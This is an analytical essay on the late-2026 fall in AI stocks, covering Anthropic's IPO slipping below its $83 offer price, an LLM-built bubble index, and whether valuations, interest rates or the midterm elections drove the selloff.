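Anthropic's listing succeeded in raising money. *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the company sold shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion in a private placement (a sale to selected investors). The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, counting shares it may still have to issue, for example to employees. The shares closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to Prokerala's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026).

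On the second day, when the whole market fell sharply, Anthropic's shares lost 9%. They slipped again on Monday 23 November, while other AI stocks rebounded. On Tuesday they fell below their $83 IPO price before the market opened, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). They touched $75.61 during the day, which put Anthropic's market value just under $1 trillion. They closed at $81.91, according to Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026).

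| Time | Price | Compared with the $83 offer |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, open | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, high | $115.10 | +39% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 20 November, close | $88.30 | +6% |
| 23 November, close | about $87.60 | +6% |
| 24 November, low | $75.61 | −9% |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | −1% |

Investors usually read a fall below the offer price as a bad sign, because the banks that run an IPO tend to set the price below what they expect the shares to fetch. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear cause for Tuesday's drop. It quotes the technology analyst Dan Ives, who thought investors were "adding risk to other names", meaning buying other shares instead. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, reports that one analyst called the fall "the real price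 discovery", while three brokerages stayed positive.

The result is hard to interpret using Lamont's test. He treated a successful listing as evidence of a bubble because it would show that the public was eager to buy into a trillion-dollar company. A weak listing could mean either that there was no bubble or that one had begun to burst. The first day's prices are poor evidence either way, because Anthropic sold only about 7% of the company in the IPO, or some 980 million shares, and a few eager buyers could move the price. By Tuesday's close, the price was within 2% of what Anthropic and its banks had asked for. Four days of trading is also a short period to judge by, and the shares rose strongly on 30 November.

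SpaceX and Anthropic were each worth more than $1 trillion when they listed, and together they make 2026 a record year for IPOs by size. Anthropic would add about $1.1 trillion to Lamont's total if counted by his method at its offer price. The Wall Street Journal reported in January that OpenAI was also planning to go public in the fourth quarter. Kim Posnett, an investment banker at Goldman Sachs, had predicted a "megacycle" of more and larger IPOs than ever before. The large IPOs arrived, but Lamont still listed small ones as a missing condition because the hundreds seen in 1999 and 2021 had not appeared. He called the question of whether SpaceX counted as a wave "tough", because one company is not enough to make a wave, but issuance may be concentrated in a market that a handful of companies dominate.

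### A bubble index built from old newspapers

A study by Marco Grotteria of London Business School and Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of the University of Cambridge tests whether financial journalists can recognise a bubble. Grotteria and Othen (2026) presented the study on the business school's website on 25 November in *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*. The headline finding was a 97% chance of an AI bubble.

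The researchers used a large language model to process about 796,000 articles from The Economist. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, the language model selected around 468,000 that substantively discussed financial markets and scored each on features such as how strongly it described speculation. Three statistical models, which weight the scores differently, then converted the scores into probabilities. The researchers checked the resulting index against 22 known bubbles in ten countries.

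The index distinguishes bubble months from normal ones moderately well. In a randomly chosen pair of one bubble month and one normal month, the index is higher in the bubble month 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, according to Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026). For the dot-com bubble the figure is 94%. Wilkins presents that 94% as the probability of a bubble before the dot-com crash, which seems to be a misreading. Hindsight may also affect these scores, because a language model that has learned how the 1990s ended could find warnings in a 1999 article that readers at the time would have missed.

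Only one of the three models produced the 97% figure; the other two put the chance of a bubble in September 2026 at about 40%. 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the model behind the 97% gave 92% at the dot-com peak, and that all three readings were high by historical standards. All three therefore indicate an unusually high risk, but only one indicates that a bubble was likely. The articles also end in 2013, and the researchers had to extend the index to 2026, which adds a source of error that isn't apparent from the 97% figure.

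The study also found that journalists warn far too often, though Grotteria said they are sometimes right. On average, their articles implied a 20% chance of a major market collapse within six months. Such collapses followed 5.7% of the time, according to 中财网's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026). *Business journalists and bubbles* (Roush, 2026), quoting the Financial Times, notes that the implied chance never fell below 12% in 170 years. Because the alarm is constant, it carries little information, so the researchers look for times when it rises well above normal.

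The index offers only loose guidance on timing. High readings have tended to precede lower returns on Nasdaq shares over the following 12 to 24 months, and adding the index to a forecast of the next year's returns cuts the error by 11%. Sputnik also reports that a crash followed whenever the index rose above 40% to 50%, a range that the two lower readings barely reach. *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) notes that none of the three probabilities measures the chance of an imminent crash. The researchers distinguish identifying a bubble from predicting when it will burst, but the business school's headline does not.

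### Does talk of a bubble mean a crash is near?

A 2025 paper by Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood gives a reason to doubt that loud warnings mean an early crash. They studied individual US shares that boomed and then collapsed between 1980 and 2023. According to *If people talk about a bubble, it’s unlikely to crash soon*, in Joachim Klement's newsletter klementoninvesting, a share had to more than double within six months, still be rising, and trade at more than five times its sales or book value per share. It then had to fall by at least half within the next two years.

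About three-quarters of these shares had halved within a year of their peak, and the rest took longer. Klement concludes that even investors who are certain of a bubble should not expect a quick crash. But a year is not very long, and it starts at the peak, which nobody can identify until later. The main difficulty is that a share can keep rising for a long time before it peaks.

Press coverage was little help in finding the peak. Talk of a bubble in the internet company Yahoo grew about a year before its shares reached their high. By the time they crashed, the proportion of articles that treated Yahoo as a bubble stock was about half its level in 1997 and 1998. Most of the shares in the study resembled Yahoo. The video-game retailer GameStop was an exception, as the press called it a bubble in 2021 before the price collapsed.

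The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A warning that comes a year before the peak does not help an investor decide when to sell, but poor returns can still follow over the next two years. The studies also differ in scope, since one covers whole markets and the other covers single companies. Stolborg and Greenwood cannot estimate how likely a booming share is to crash, because they selected shares that had crashed.

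AI stocks do not clearly match either example. Lamont was answering claims of an AI bubble in November 2025, about a year before the fall, which resembles Yahoo's case. But the warnings had not faded by September 2026, which is more like GameStop's. Klement did not predict which path AI stocks would take. Among the largest AI companies, Nvidia came close to the study's threshold for a bust, having fallen about 48% from its peak by late November. The S&P 500 fell 11.6%, far less than the losses in the study.

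## The view that a sound boom is correcting

Other investors agreed that AI shares had become too expensive by October, but thought the business behind them was sound. They pointed out that AI companies' profits were still rising, customers wanted more chips than manufacturers could supply, and AI systems were improving quickly. They also noted that share prices fell in the autumn while profit forecasts did not, so someone who bought in late November paid less for the same expected profit.

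### Who argued it

The economist Ed Yardeni, whose firm sells market research to subscribers, was among the most persistent defenders of this view. In *US MARKETS CALL* on 7 November, two days after the big fall, Yardeni (2026) wrote that the backlash against AI was "another speed bump, not a roadblock". He had warned readers on 15 September to be careful until after the midterms, so he deserves some credit for expecting a correction, though he judged its size less well. In *US MARKETS CALL* of 28 November (2026), he recounts that he cut his year-end forecast for the S&P 500 from 8,400 to 7,900 in September, and to 7,500 the day after the November low. He still expects 10,000 by the end of 2029.

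Tom Lee of Fundstrat, another firm that sells research, was more optimistic. Lee (2026), in *2027 OUTLOOK (Lee)*, forecast on 30 November that the S&P 500 would end 2027 at 8,900, 21% above that day's close. He expects investors to pay a higher multiple of profits again.

Two people who manage other people's savings made a more cautious version of the case in Institutional Investor's *The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania*. Brad Conger, chief investment officer of Hirtle & Co., said of AI capital spending, "I don't think a single fundamental part of the story has changed." He blamed the earlier frenzy on "mania and animal spirits". Paul O'Brien, a trustee of the $14 billion Wyoming Retirement System, saw strong demand and no bubble yet, but thought it impossible to have much confidence in prices.

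If nothing fundamental changed while prices fell, as Conger says, then either the October prices or the November prices were wrong. He thinks the October prices were too high. He traces the fall to early October, when several AI infrastructure companies delayed or cancelled their stock market listings, among them the Australian cloud company Firmus Grid and the Singaporean data-centre operator AirTrunk. Investors first moved into chipmakers, then into hyperscalers, which seemed safer, and eventually sold those too.

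Larry Berman (2026), who presents an investing programme on Canadian television, also called the fall a correction, but in *AI correction not likely over* he doubted that it had ended. He was watching CoreWeave and similar companies, which investors call "neoclouds". A fund that tracks these companies had lost about half its value in a few months.

Lam Research's plan to buy back up to $25 billion of its shares suggests, by Lamont's reasoning, that its executives thought the shares were cheap, although the company is free to spend far less.

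### Profits rose, with chipmakers far ahead

S&P 500 companies were on course to report third-quarter profits per share more than 25% higher than a year earlier, the third quarter in a row with growth above 25%, according to FactSet data cited in Associated Press' *Nvidia and other AI stocks fall* (2026).

This growth depended heavily on chips. Butters (2026) reported in FactSet's *Earnings Insight* that, as of 4 September, analysts expected the quarter's profits to rise 28.5% across the index and 125% at makers of chips and chipmaking equipment. His figures imply that these companies accounted for roughly $76 billion, or 43%, of the expected $176 billion increase. Without them, the index's profits would have grown about 18%. Energy companies, whose profits analysts expected to double because oil prices had risen, accounted for another 15% of the increase.

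Later figures from FactSet show that the Magnificent Seven's profits grew more slowly in the third quarter than those of the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. For the fourth quarter, analysts forecast growth of 23.6% for the seven and 30.6% for the rest, according to EconoTimes' *FactSet Sees S&P 500’s Other 493 Outpacing Magnificent Seven in Q4 Earnings* (2026). The faster growth of the 493 is not evidence that profits would keep growing without AI spending, because the group includes Micron, Broadcom and AMD.

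Companies also beat forecasts by less than usual. Third-quarter profits were 2.7% above analysts' estimates, compared with a five-year average of 7.5%, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026). Much of the difference came from changes in the forecasts. Analysts usually cut them during a quarter, by an average of 2.2% in recent years, which makes them easier to beat. This time they had raised them by 1.3% by early September. Profits were about 4% above forecasts made at the start of the quarter, compared with about 5% in a typical recent quarter. The results were good, but investors had already expected most of the good news.

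### Forecasts held while prices fell

FactSet combines analysts' forecasts into a single profit-per-share figure for the S&P 500. For 2026, this figure rose from $340.49 at the end of June to $361.38 at the end of August. By 3 December it was $367.07, according to MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026). Forecasts therefore rose 1.6% between the end of August and 3 December, while the index at one point closed 11.6% below its record. Arithmetically, the whole fall came from a lower valuation multiple.

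The usual multiple is the forward price-to-earnings ratio (forward P/E), the index divided by expected profits over the next 12 months. It was already falling before the selloff. By 21 October, expected profits had risen 31% since the start of the year and the index only 13.3%, so the ratio was down 13.5%, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026). On 5 November it reached 17.7, the lowest since November 2023, according to figures from the market commentator Charlie Bilello in 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026).

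| Date | Forward P/E of the S&P 500 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 20.4 | Butters |
| 4 September | 19.5 | Butters |
| 6 October | about 19 | Estimate from the 5 November figure |
| 5 November | 17.7 | 24/7 Wall St. |
| 20 November | about 16.5 | Estimate from the 5 November figure |
| 4 December | about 17.1 | Index level divided by the 2027 profit forecast |

The estimates for 6 October and 20 November assume that forecasts changed little around those dates. The average was 19.8 over the past five years, 19.1 over ten and 17.6 over fifteen. Shares in early November were therefore cheap compared with the past five or ten years, and ordinary compared with the past fifteen.

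By forward P/E, shares were not unusually expensive even at the October record, although in January Lamont's CAPE ratio was close to its dot-com peak. CAPE uses profits from the past ten years, while forward P/E uses profits that companies have yet to earn, so the two differ widely when profits rise by about 30% in a year. An investor who relies on forward P/E is assuming that the AI boom's profits will last, which is the point in dispute.

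Analysts expect profits of $427.70 per share in 2027, which would be a record. Over the past 25 years, their forecasts for the coming year have been 5.9% too high on average, and they were too high in 16 of those years. If the 2027 forecast is too high by the average amount, profits would be about $403 per share, still 10% more than in 2026. The forecast would probably be further off in a recession, and Yardeni admits that analysts usually notice recessions late. Forecasts that held steady for six weeks are therefore weak evidence that profits are safe.

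Yardeni also accepts that a falling multiple has often been an early sign of recession. In *A Thanksgiving Serving Of Economic Optimism*, Yardeni (2026) argued that investors had wrongly feared a recession in 2018 and 2020 and were probably wrong again. The 2020 example fails because the United States did have a recession that year, a short and very deep one. Three days later he cited 2022 instead, which suits his argument better. His other evidence was a survey of investment newsletters in which the ratio of optimists to pessimists had dropped from 3.88 in August to 1.13. Some investors treat such pessimism as a reason to buy, but he noted that the ratio had stayed below 1 for weeks during past bear markets.

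### Demand for chips

O'Brien's evidence for strong demand was "rising rental prices for even old GPU chips". GPUs are the processors that run most AI systems. Rents are a useful test of demand because owners of older chips would have to cut their prices first in a glut. Rising rents suggest that customers who cannot get or afford new chips are settling for old ones.

Trade figures also support this view. South Korea, home to two of the largest makers of memory chips, exported goods worth a record $121.64 billion in November, more than double the figure a year earlier. Chips accounted for a large share of the increase, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise* (2026). The total covers all goods and measures their value, so higher chip prices would raise it even if factories shipped no more chips. Customers may also have ordered November's deliveries months before the selloff.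 The figure is good evidence that demand had not collapsed by November, but it cannot rule out cancellations in 2027.

Conger saw a sign of weaker demand among AI companies' customers. Since June, AI companies had sharply cut the price of tokens, the small units of text they use to bill for their models. He took this to mean that customers would not buy unlimited amounts at any price. Lower token prices may also reflect lower computing costs, which would let AI companies cut prices without losing money.

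### AI ability as an argument for the shares

AI systems improved a lot during the year before the selloff. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI systems real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best system scored 2.5%. On 9 November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

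This result matters more to investors than an exam score, because clients had paid people to do these projects. If a system can do two-fifths of them acceptably, its developer could earn part of that money and would need more chips to run the system. But the market's rebound ended two days after Anthropic published the score, and AI shares then fell steeply. Either investors had already expected such progress, or they doubted something else, such as which companies would profit from it.

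Better AI can also hurt listed companies. Adobe's shares had fallen 38% in 2026 by early December, as investors worried that AI tools would reduce the need for design software. Rapid progress is strong evidence that AI is useful, but it gives investors much less reason to own any particular share.

### Whether the fall was confined to AI

Market breadth, the number of rising shares compared with the number of falling ones, is one test of this view. If investors had feared for the whole economy, shares in shops, banks and builders should have fallen along with shares in chipmakers.

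Most US shares rose on 22 October and again on 24 November, although the S&P 500 fell on both days. On 24 November the retailers Dollar Tree and Kohl's gained more than 10% after reporting good profits. The Dow rose on seven trading days in a row up to 2 December. According to Xinhua's closing figure for 1 December, it was only about 1% below its 6 October level, while the Nasdaq Composite was still down 10%.

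The equal-weight S&P 500, which gives every company the same influence, is a better guide to the typical share than the Dow. Yardeni reported that it was near its record on 7 November and had not entered a correction by 28 November. This is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that investors were expecting a recession, because most companies' shares would then have fallen much further.

The selling was broader from 16 to 19 November, when small companies fell about as much as the Nasdaq Composite. Over the whole period, though, breadth fits a fall centred on AI and counts against a general fear of recession. Most other shares could also rise if a bubble in a single industry burst while the rest of the economy was healthy, so breadth cannot show that AI shares were worth their October prices, or that their fall was a correction rather than the end of a bubble.

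### The objection that chip profits are customers' spending

The main objection is that the profits in these forecasts come largely from the same spending that investors doubt is wise. Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports a $7 billion profit at once, while the cloud company spreads its cost over the chips' working life, perhaps $2 billion a year for five years. Even if the chips never earn anything, the purchase adds $5 billion to the two companies' combined profit in the first year. It then reduces that profit by $2 billion in each of the next four years, for a total loss of $3 billion.

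An index containing both companies therefore looks most profitable while the building continues. If customers stop buying, the chipmaker's profits disappear, but the cloud company still has years of costs to report. A low forward P/E offers little protection, because the forecasts assume that customers will keep buying.

In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers thought that at least one of the largest AI infrastructure providers would announce a spending cut within six months. The share who said companies were investing too much exceeded the share who disagreed by a record 38 percentage points. Stringham (2026), who earns his living helping companies adopt AI, cites both figures in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it* but regards the doubts as healthy. Conger thought the spending would pay off only under "heroic assumptions" about revenue, and noted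 that even Meta now had to pay more to borrow.

Defenders of the boom can reply that customers were still buying. Rents for old chips were rising, and analysts raised their fourth-quarter profit forecasts in the middle of the selloff. Lower share prices also left some room for profits to miss forecasts. At the close on 4 December, 2027 profits could have fallen about 11% short before the S&P 500 became more expensive, relative to profits, than its ten-year average.

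That margin is just large enough to absorb a serious setback in chips. On the September figures, if the chip industry's profits returned to their level of a year earlier, the index's profits would drop by nearly 10%. The chip companies' profits would drop by 56%, so their shares could still be far too expensive even if the index was not.

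## The view that interest rates drove the fall

Profit forecasts held up in the autumn while share prices fell, so investors were paying less for each dollar of expected profit. Higher interest rates are the textbook explanation. The ten-year Treasury yield rose from just under 4% in late February to 5.31% on 5 October, the day before the S&P 500's record, and people who blame rates think AI share prices could not stay so high for long with yields at that level. This view can be combined with the bubble view, as Sharma did when he predicted that rising yields would end the boom.

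### Why US rates were rising

Few investors expected the rise. In late April, banks and investors surveyed by the central bank still expected two quarter-point cuts within a year, according to that month's minutes from the Federal Reserve (2026). Options prices implied only about a 30% chance of an increase by early 2027.

The war with Iran had already begun by then. Since the United States and Israel attacked in February, the price of Brent crude, the international benchmark for oil, has swung between roughly $72 and $114 a barrel, according to Newsday. It was about $95 on 2 December, after attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, revived worries about supply. Expensive oil raises fuel prices at once and, more slowly, the cost of making and moving other goods. US prices were rising by more than 3% a year in the autumn, above the Federal Reserve's 2%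 target.

In September the Fed raised its main interest rate for the first time in three years, to a range of 3.75% to 4.00%. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, cited a strengthening economy, inflation above the target and geopolitical "hot spots", according to EY's *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16* (2026). Twelve officials expected one more quarter-point increase in 2026 and four expected two. The median forecast showed no cuts in 2027.

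The Fed then left rates unchanged at its meeting of 27 and 28 October, although two officials, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, voted for an increase. The minutes came out on 18 November, in the middle of the worst week for shares. *Fed policymakers focused on inflation risks in October* (Schneider, 2026) reported that "almost all" policymakers thought further increases would be necessary if the economy developed as they expected, and that a few supporters of the pause had found it "a close call". Two officials were open to a half-point increase, twice the usual size.

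By then inflation had spread well beyond petrol. Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, had run at an annual rate of about 3.5% over three months, according to Christopher Waller, a Fed governor who called for a half-point rate increase on the day of the minutes. ABC News' *Fed minutes* (2026) reports that most officials feared inflation would persist even after tariffs and the building of AI infrastructure stopped pushing up prices. Traders put the chance of a rate increase at the 8–9 December meeting near 95%, and by 1 December they had fully priced in a quarter point, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026).

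The Fed directly controls only very short-term rates. Ten-year yields depend on what bond buyers will accept, and some were worried about government debt. Yields rose at the start of October despite a weak jobs report, which would normally lower them (Duprey, 2026, *Global Bond Selloff Pushes U.S. Treasury Yields to 24-Year Highs*). *Bond yields are hovering near multi-year highs* (Revell, 2026) pointed to federal budget deficits. The Treasury had been buying back its own bonds, with little visible effect on yields. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had to defend the programme in Congress in September (Ruberry, 2026, *US 10-year yield hits highest level since 2007*).

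Hyperscalers were also selling so many bonds to fund the AI boom that they might have been driving up borrowing costs for everyone. The economist Robin Brooks used the selloff to test this in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026). He reasoned that if AI borrowing had raised long-term yields, they should have dropped once investors began to doubt that the data centres would go ahead. He found that two-year and ten-year yields did fall in the first week of November, but the yield that markets implied for a ten-year bond bought in ten years' time did not. He attributes this to public debt.

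His test covers a single week, and a company whose shares have fallen may still sell all the bonds it planned to. I would not put much weight on the test alone.

### How a higher yield lowers a share's price

A share is worth what its future payouts are worth today. If the payouts grow at a steady rate for ever, the sum simplifies to:

price = next year's payout ÷ (r − g)

Here r is the yearly return investors require and g is the yearly growth of the payouts. Investors can earn the Treasury yield with almost no risk, so r is that yield plus an extra return for the risk of owning shares. When the yield rises and the extra return stays the same, r rises by the same amount as the yield.

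Take a fast-growing company that will pay $4 next year, with payouts growing at 5%, and a slow one that will pay $7, growing at 2%. At a required return of 9%, both shares are worth $100. Now let r rise by half a percentage point:

| Growth of payouts | Price at r = 9% | Price at r = 9.5% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4 ÷ 0.04 = $100 | $4 ÷ 0.045 = $88.89 | −11% |
| 2% | $7 ÷ 0.07 = $100 | $7 ÷ 0.075 = $93.33 | −7% |

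The fast grower loses more because more of its value lies in payouts many years away, and a higher rate reduces the present value of those payouts most. Investors expect AI companies to earn much of their profit far in the future, so a rise in yields should lower their share prices more than a grocer's. The formula gives only rough estimates of these losses because no company grows at a constant rate forever.

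A rough calculation shows that rates could have mattered a great deal before the selloff. The ten-year yield rose by about 0.8 percentage points between the end of 2025 and 22 October, from 4.15% to 4.96%. If r had risen by the same amount, from 9% to 9.8%, the fast grower's price would have dropped 17% relative to its payouts, and the slow grower's 10%. The forward P/E of the S&P 500 fell 13.5% over almost the same period. Higher rates alone could explain a fall of that size, though investors may have had other reasons to pay less.

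The formula implies that share prices should have risen after the October record. The Treasury yield fell by about 0.4 percentage points between 5 October and 20 November, and a fall in r from 9.4% to 9% should have made the fast grower's shares 10% more expensive. Instead, the forward P/E of the whole index fell from about 19 to about 16.5. Rates can't explain that unless investors also began to demand a much larger extra return for risk, and something other than the Treasury yield would have had to cause that change.

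Citigroup analysts argued in October that the AI boom was weakening the usual link between bond yields and share valuations, according to EconoTimes' *AI Boom Weakens Interest Rate Impact on Stocks, Citi Says* (2026). The record of 6 October, set when yields were near their highest since 2002, fits that argument.

### Data centres that cost more to finance

Higher rates can also hurt AI companies by making borrowing more expensive. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for a data centre that earns $900 million a year before interest. At 6% it pays $600 million in interest and keeps $300 million. At 7% it keeps only $200 million, a third less. Companies pay the higher rate on new loans and on old ones they have to replace, but not on bonds they have already sold at a fixed rate. Higher rates therefore mainly affect projects that haven't started yet. When a builder drops one, chipmakers and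 power suppliers lose orders even if they have little debt.

AI shares had been swinging for months on this worry, according to the Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). *Interest rise starts to hit AI boom* (2026), from the World Socialist Web Site, a partisan outlet, blamed higher rates for a fall of as much as 28% in CoreWeave's shares in mid-October. CoreWeave is a sensible place to look for the effect of rates because it buys its chips largely with borrowed money.

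CoreWeave's later price moves do not follow Treasury yields well. The stock gained 24.7% on 11 November, in a week when the ten-year yield made its biggest jump since April 2025. It lost 12% on both 20 November and 4 December, when yields fell. However, interest costs build up over months, so their effect may not show in daily prices.

Treasury yields are also only part of an AI company's borrowing costs. Lenders add a credit spread, an extra charge for the risk that the borrower won't repay. By late July, hyperscalers' spreads had widened further compared with those of other companies with good credit ratings, according to the Federal Reserve's July minutes (2026). The war and the Fed raised borrowing costs for everyone, but a spread that widens mainly for hyperscalers comes from lenders' doubts about them, so some of the increase in their borrowing costs was due to weaker confidence in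 AI.

### Whether share prices followed yields

The ten-year yield rose during the summer but closed below 5% throughout August. On 15 September it touched 5.04%, its highest since July 2007, according to Xinhua's *US 10-year treasury yield hits highest level since 2007 amid inflation fears* (2026). It first closed above 5% on 21 September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Breaks 5% for the First Time This Cycle* (2026), and peaked two weeks later.

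The October and November figures in the table below come from Morningstar's *10-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 4.919%* (2026), Morningstar's *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.845%* (2026), EconoTimes' *US 10-year Treasury yield falls 0.20 point over the week* (2026), EconoTimes' *US 10-year Treasury yield falls 0.06 point over week* (2026) and 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Hits 5.15%, Squeezing Stocks and Mortgages* (2026). Some figures are official yields, which the government calculates from quotes at about 3:30 pm, and others use prices from half an hour earlier, so differences of a few hundredths of a point are not meaningful.

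| Date | Ten-year yield | S&P 500 below its record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October | 5.31% | Record set the next day |
| 22 October | 4.96% | 2.0% |
| 5 November | Below 4.85% | 5.9% |
| 13 November | 5.15% | 3.3% |
| 19 November | 5.04% | 8.2% |
| 20 November | About 4.9% | 11.6% |
| 23 November | 4.92% | 7.4% |
| 25 November | 4.85% | 8.1% |
| 2 December | 5.08% | 5.3% |
| 4 December | About 5.02% | 6.7% |

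Shares tended to be stronger when yields were higher, the reverse of what would be expected if yields had been driving them from week to week. The yield was above 5% just before the worst week and again in early December, and both times the S&P 500 was within about 5% of its record. On 5 November, the first day of very heavy losses, the yield was lower than on any other date in the table.

The week that ended on 13 November is awkward for the rates view. 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Holds Above 5% for 27 Days* (2026) relays a social-media post about a weekly rise of 0.29 of a point, which can only be that week, since yields fell in the next one. The S&P 500 gained about 2.5% over the same five days. (The 27 days in the headline are a count for the whole year. They were not consecutive.)

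Better evidence for the rates view comes from within that week. On Thursday 12 November the yield went back above 5% as oil prices rose and investors expected more Fed increases, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Treasury Yield Rises Above 5% as Oil Prices Advance* (2026). The S&P 500's seven-day losing run began the same day. On Friday yields rose and shares fell again. These two days are probably the best starting point for the argument that rates set off the November selloff.

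But interest rates account for little of the fall. The index was only 3.3% below its record on Friday evening, and it lost a further 8.6% the following week, when the ten-year yield fell on all five days. The two-year yield, which depends more closely on what investors expect from the Fed, also fell 0.10 percentage points between 12 and 19 November, even though the Fed minutes and Waller's call for a half-point increase both came in that period.

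### Days when yields and AI shares fell together

On 20 November yields fell sharply while Nvidia lost 14% of its value. Frightened investors were moving money from shares into government bonds, which lowers yields. The fall in yields may therefore have been a result of the share selloff, so it is only weak evidence against the view that rates started it.

The reverse happened during the recovery. Yields rose early on 1 December because the share rebound had reduced demand for safe investments, according to the Morningstar report on that day's trading. Comparing yields with share prices therefore tends to understate any harm from rates during a panic, and the table above has this weakness too.

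Days when yields moved for reasons unrelated to AI help test the rates view. On 4 December, for example, a weak jobs report lowered yields and made a half-point Fed increase look less likely. The homebuilders Lennar and D.R. Horton, whose shares depend on cheap borrowing, rose 1% and 1.9%, as the rates view predicts, but Nvidia fell about 8%. Fears of a recession are unlikely to explain the chipmakers' fall, because more stocks in the S&P 500 rose than fell. The chipmakers had bad news of their own: OpenAI was behind its revenue targets, and Nvidia's chief executive was under scrutiny after some of the company's most advanced chips ended up in China, as Newsday reported.

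AI shares rose on 1 December even as signs of a stronger economy made investors worry about higher rates, which held other shares back, according to *Nvidia and other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (Choe, 2026). AI shares also did not benefit on 4 November, when yields were dropping sharply after the election and the S&P 500 had its best day in three months. Newsday reported that oil prices and bond yields had steadied by the next morning, when AI shares were falling again.

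By contrast, rates look like the immediate cause of a loss of roughly the size seen on 14 October, when the S&P 500 fell 1.1%. Unexpectedly fast inflation had raised the odds of a Fed increase that day, and AI shares fell hardest. The index lost far more on 5 November (4.4%) and 20 November (3.7%). The timing makes it doubtful that the Fed caused even the October decline. On 7 October, the day after the index's record, the Fed published minutes in which most officials expected another increase in 2026, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve officials expect another rate hike will be needed this year* (2026). Six days later the index was only 13 points below its record.

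High interest rates may still have been a background pressure. They had already lowered what investors would pay for a dollar of profit and made unbuilt data centres harder to justify. Investors who lost faith in AI shares could also move their money into safe bonds paying 5%, which made selling more attractive than in a year when bonds paid 2%. Under these conditions, the same bad news may cause a much larger fall, though it is hard to say how much larger.

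The Fed's meeting on 8 and 9 December is unlikely to settle the matter. Traders have already priced in a quarter-point increase, so share prices should hardly react to one. Only a surprise, such as a half-point increase or none at all, would clearly show how much AI shares still depend on the Fed.

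## The view that the midterm elections drove the fall

Treasury yields were falling when AI shares first fell sharply on 5 November, so many investors blamed the midterm elections held two days earlier. Democrats had won control of Congress and of several states where companies planned to build data centres, and many of the winners had promised to slow or stop construction. In this view, investors sold AI shares because they expected fewer data centres to be built.

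### What the Democrats won

Newspapers called the result a "blue wave", after the Democratic Party's colour. Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives, giving them at least 260 of 435. They gained nine in the Senate, where they will hold 56 of 100, counting two allied independents. They also took the governorships of Alaska, Georgia, Iowa, Nevada, Ohio and Texas from Republicans, and will govern 30 of the 50 states.

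Three of the new governors worried data-centre investors most, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Democrat wins will slow data center construction*:

- Gina Hinojosa, who beat Governor Greg Abbott in Texas, promised an immediate moratorium (a temporary ban) on new data centres and an end to their tax breaks.
- Amy Acton in Ohio wanted a moratorium unless developers paid all their utility costs, hired union labour and met environmental standards.
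- Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia promised a temporary statewide pause to study the effects on electricity bills, communities and the environment.

ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a count by Data Center Watch, a project of the consultancy 10a Labs, covering 34 winning candidates for governor. Of these, 32 supported tighter rules on data centres and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that developers lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres.

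### From votes to chip profits

The fear is that a state will refuse or delay permits, so a company cannot open a data centre on time. With nowhere to put new chips, the company would buy fewer of them, and chipmakers would earn less, as would the firms that sell power and cooling equipment. These effects do not always follow, because the company may build in another state or put new chips into a data centre it already has.

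Texas mattered most because so much of the planned building was there. The state had a quarter of planned US AI infrastructure, according to a CNN figure cited in Bickerton's *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (2026), and nearly half of the capacity due to open in 2028, according to Axios' *Everything you need to know about last night in under 1,000 words* (2026). UBS analysts estimated that pauses could put about 30% of the US capacity expected in 2028 at risk, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI investment fears drive global stock sell-off*.

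As a rough calculation, suppose a chipmaker's shares trade at $100 and it earns $5 a year per share. If it lost 30% of its profit only in 2028, it would lose $1.50 per share, or 1.5% of the share price. This assumes that all its customers are US data centres and that the lost orders never come back. If the orders arrived a year late, the loss would be much smaller. If it lost 30% of its profit every year, the shares should fall by about 30%.

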